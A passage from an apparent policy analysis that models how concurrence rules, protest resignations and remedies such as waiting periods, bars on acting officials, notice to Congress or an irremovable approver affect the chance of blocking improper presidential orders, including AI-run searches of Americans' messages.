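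This part of the model fits 2021 better than the simple formula does. Clark was certain to sign, so c was effectively 1, but the threatened resignations would have done more harm than the change was worth. In 1973 Nixon wanted to stop Cox more than he wanted to avoid the harm.

Academic publishing offers a larger set of cases with a similar structure. Cumming (2026), in *Owning What Can Quit*, examined 57 mass resignations by journal editors and board members. A publisher that owns a journal can replace its editor, and the board's only real leverage is to resign and take some of the journal's reputation with it. In Cumming's model, the owner backs down before the board resigns if the threat is credible and the reputation at stake is worth more than the change. The owner did not back down after the board resigned in any of the 19 disputes over replacing an editor. The *European Law Journal*'s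 publisher did withdraw an appointment in 2018, before its board resigned.

For officials, then, a threat to resign is useful mainly before the president acts. But the figures can't show how often such threats work, because a list of mass resignations leaves out most of the journal owners who gave way before their boards resigned. Justice Department lawyers also can't found a rival department the way a journal's board can found a rival journal.

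### What research on resignation suggests about c

Resigning in protest has hurt the careers of American officials. For their 1975 book *Resignation in Protest*, Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck studied officials who had resigned during the twentieth century. Only 8.7% had done so in protest (Shapiro, 1976, *Book Review*). Of those who protested, 3% later regained a post of equal or higher rank, compared with 20% of those who left quietly. In Britain, where ministers keep their seats in Parliament after resigning, 53.8% went public with their protest, and 45.2% of those returned to an equal or higher post. Weisband and Franck concluded that "ostracism, rather than respectability, is the probable reward" for American dissenters (quoted in Davis, 2017, *Muslim Ban or Otherwise*).

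Shapiro objected that such statistics cannot separate the effect of protesting from other causes, such as a change of administration or an official's loss of interest in government. That is a fair criticism of the exact percentages, but the gap between the two countries still suggests that c depends partly on what happens to officials afterwards, and that those with another position to go to will refuse more often.

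Protest resignations have since become more visible. In *Should We Stay or Should We Go*, Clark (2021) counted more than a hundred during Trump's first term, including 27 by Trump appointees and some by people who were not full-time federal employees. Early in the second term, the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington reported in *Public servants with nearly 450 years of experience have resigned in protest* that 72 officials had publicly quit over orders they thought illegal or contrary to their oath. Neither count gives a value for c, because nobody knows how many officials received similar orders and complied.

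Some people who object stay because they hope to limit the damage. Clark describes Erica Newland, a Justice Department lawyer who narrowed Trump's orders to make them lawful and later decided this had helped the administration defend them in court. An attorney general might likewise approve a slightly narrower search of Americans' messages, believing a successor would approve something worse. Quick replacement strengthens that argument, so it may raise c as well as n.

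Surveys find more willingness to resist than the resignation figures suggest. In *Bureaucratic Resistance in Times of Democratic Backsliding*, Guedes-Neto and Peters (2025) asked 942 officials in Brazil, Britain and the United States how they would react to illiberal policies. Many were ready to resist, though the Americans were the least ready. In a poll of American troops, four in five understood the duty to disobey illegal orders (Air Force Times, *4 in 5 US troops surveyed understand duty to disobey illegal orders*, 2025). These are answers to hypothetical questions, and respondents risked nothing by saying they would resist.

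Much of this resistance is also quiet. In an experiment with 557 Brazilian treasury attorneys, Lobo, Marinho and colleagues (2025) found that many would shirk antidemocratic instructions, while fewer would sabotage them. Shirking is normally a weak form of resistance because someone else can do the work. It is stronger under a concurrence rule, where an attorney general who keeps putting off signing blocks the order, at least until the president notices and demands an answer.

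### Whether officials decide independently

The formula assumes that one person's refusal has no effect on the next person's decision. Research suggests that a refusal could make the next person either more or less likely to refuse.

One official's refusal can encourage others to refuse. In an experiment with 2,481 Brazilian civil servants, described in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Mariana Costa Silveira and colleagues found that support from peers, professional associations and trusted complaint channels made participants more willing to resist openly. Fewer than 1% of those invited took part, so the participants may have been unusually interested in the subject. But the result fits what happened in 2021, when Rosen's colleagues acted together. If an attorney general's refusal persuades the likely successors that the order is illegal, fifteen tries at getting consent may be little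 more likely to succeed than one.

A refusal can also make the next person more willing to comply, as it did with Bork, who feared that a third departure would cripple the Justice Department. Punishment has a similar effect. One official interviewed for *Accounting for Institutional Limitations on Agency Under Trump* (Blog of the APA, 2025) described losing duties for asking questions while more compliant colleagues were promoted.

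Over a longer period, the people most likely to refuse may leave before anyone asks them. Alon-Barkat, Gilad and colleagues (2025), in *Career Civil Servants’ Socially Embedded Responses to Democratic Backsliding*, surveyed Israeli civil servants during the government's 2023 attempt to weaken the Supreme Court. Those who saw a threat to democracy were more inclined to quit and less inclined to speak up. If they leave and the government's supporters stay, c rises among the remaining candidates. The study mostly measured intentions, but there are signs of such departures in the United States. According to The Conversation, more than a quarter of the senior officials interviewed by the sociologist Jaime Kucinskas left during Trump's first term, while departures around a change of president are usually below 10%.

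In the formal model in *Quitting in protest*, moderates are the most likely to leave, while officials with more extreme views may stay and wait for another president. If so, some strong objectors would remain, but a president choosing an attorney general would have no reason to pick one of them.

Independence is therefore a poor assumption for officials chosen by the same president, and the model's estimate of the value of a second such office is probably too high. The assumption is more reasonable for officials with different backgrounds and routes into office.

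### Four remedies compared

The table assumes fourteen days, one-day replacement unless a remedy prevents it, and successors no more willing than the incumbent.

| Rule | Chance of blocking an improper order, c = 0.3 | Same, c = 0.9 | Cost when an order is proper and urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | under 0.01 | almost 0 | Very low. A successor can correct a mistaken refusal the next day |
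| Thirty-day wait for new concurring officials | 0.70 | 0.10 | A mistaken refusal or a recent vacancy can block the order for a month |
| No acting officials | 0.70 | 0.10 | Nobody can sign until the Senate confirms a successor |
| Automatic notice to Congress | 0.70 if it deters dismissals; otherwise under 0.01 | 0.10 if it deters dismissals; otherwise almost 0 | Little delay, but a risk of leaks |
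| An additional approver whom the president cannot dismiss, with c = 0.3 | at least 0.70 | at least 0.70 | Nobody can replace an approver who wrongly refuses |

The waiting period works well against an order that soon loses its value, but secret searches of Americans' messages might be useful for years. Over one year, a thirty-day wait leaves time for thirteen tries, and the chance of blocking the order falls back to 0.01. Protection would then have to come mostly from the political damage caused by repeated dismissals.

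A bar on acting officials holds up better over a year, because the Senate is unlikely to confirm thirteen attorneys general and can reject a nominee who seems too eager to sign. But a list of substitutes can weaken it. Jonas and McWhorter's draft bill names two stand-ins for the defense secretary, so a president could ask three people for that signature without a new confirmation, which would lower the probability of failure from 0.70 to 0.34.

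Both remedies also make it harder to get a proper order approved. In the model, the same rules apply to good and bad orders, so anything that prolongs a justified refusal also prolongs a mistaken one. Suppose a lawful change to the AI system must take effect within two days to stop a cyberattack, and officials approve proper orders 95% of the time. With one-day replacement, the president can ask three officials, and all three wrongly refuse only about once in 8,000 cases. With either remedy, the president can ask only one official, who wrongly refuses once in 20 cases. If the office is also vacant or its holder is too new to sign 10% of the time, the failure rate is about one in seven.

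An emergency exception would lessen that drawback, but a president could misuse it. Letting an order take effect for 48 hours without consent is tolerable if someone can undo its effects. It is much less tolerable if the order is to search private messages, since an AI system could finish the search in that time.

Automatic notice to Congress is the easiest remedy to adopt, but its effect is the hardest to quantify. It does not change c or n, but it makes dismissing an official politically riskier if Congress cares about the dismissal. It may also make the people who would carry out the order more willing to refuse. Oberfield's *Military Personnel, Order Following, and Anti-Democratic Leadership* (2026) found that a pro-democracy message from a bipartisan Congress made American servicemembers more willing to disobey unlawful orders, while one from military leaders had no effect. However,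 a divided Congress might receive the notice and never send such a message.

The notice should go straight to Congress. Clark recounts how the intelligence official whose complaint led to Trump's first impeachment began by alerting a CIA lawyer. The agency's general counsel then contacted the White House, where one of the lawyers looking into the matter had himself hidden the record of the call at issue. The complaint reached Congress because the official also went to a congressional aide and an inspector general.

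Notice is more useful when combined with a waiting period. If the successor can sign the next morning, Congress learns of the dismissal too late to prevent anything. With a thirty-day wait, it can hold hearings or threaten to cut off funding while the limit on searches is still in place.

When c is 0.9 everywhere else, the figure stays at 0.70 only because the president cannot dismiss one approver, whose answer doesn't change when the other officials are replaced. *Presidential directives in a resistant bureaucracy* (2020) formally models a president who can remove appointees but not career staff. In that model, the power to dismiss some subordinates can help a president get results but does not guarantee them. Requiring the protected person's signature would make the obstacle much firmer.

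For searches of Americans' messages, that approver could lawfully be a judge, and having several judges on call would reduce the risk that none is available. But if the government could take a rejected request to another judge, n would start to rise again. A refusal should therefore bind the other judges unless a higher court reverses it, so a fast appeal must be available in case the first judge is wrong.
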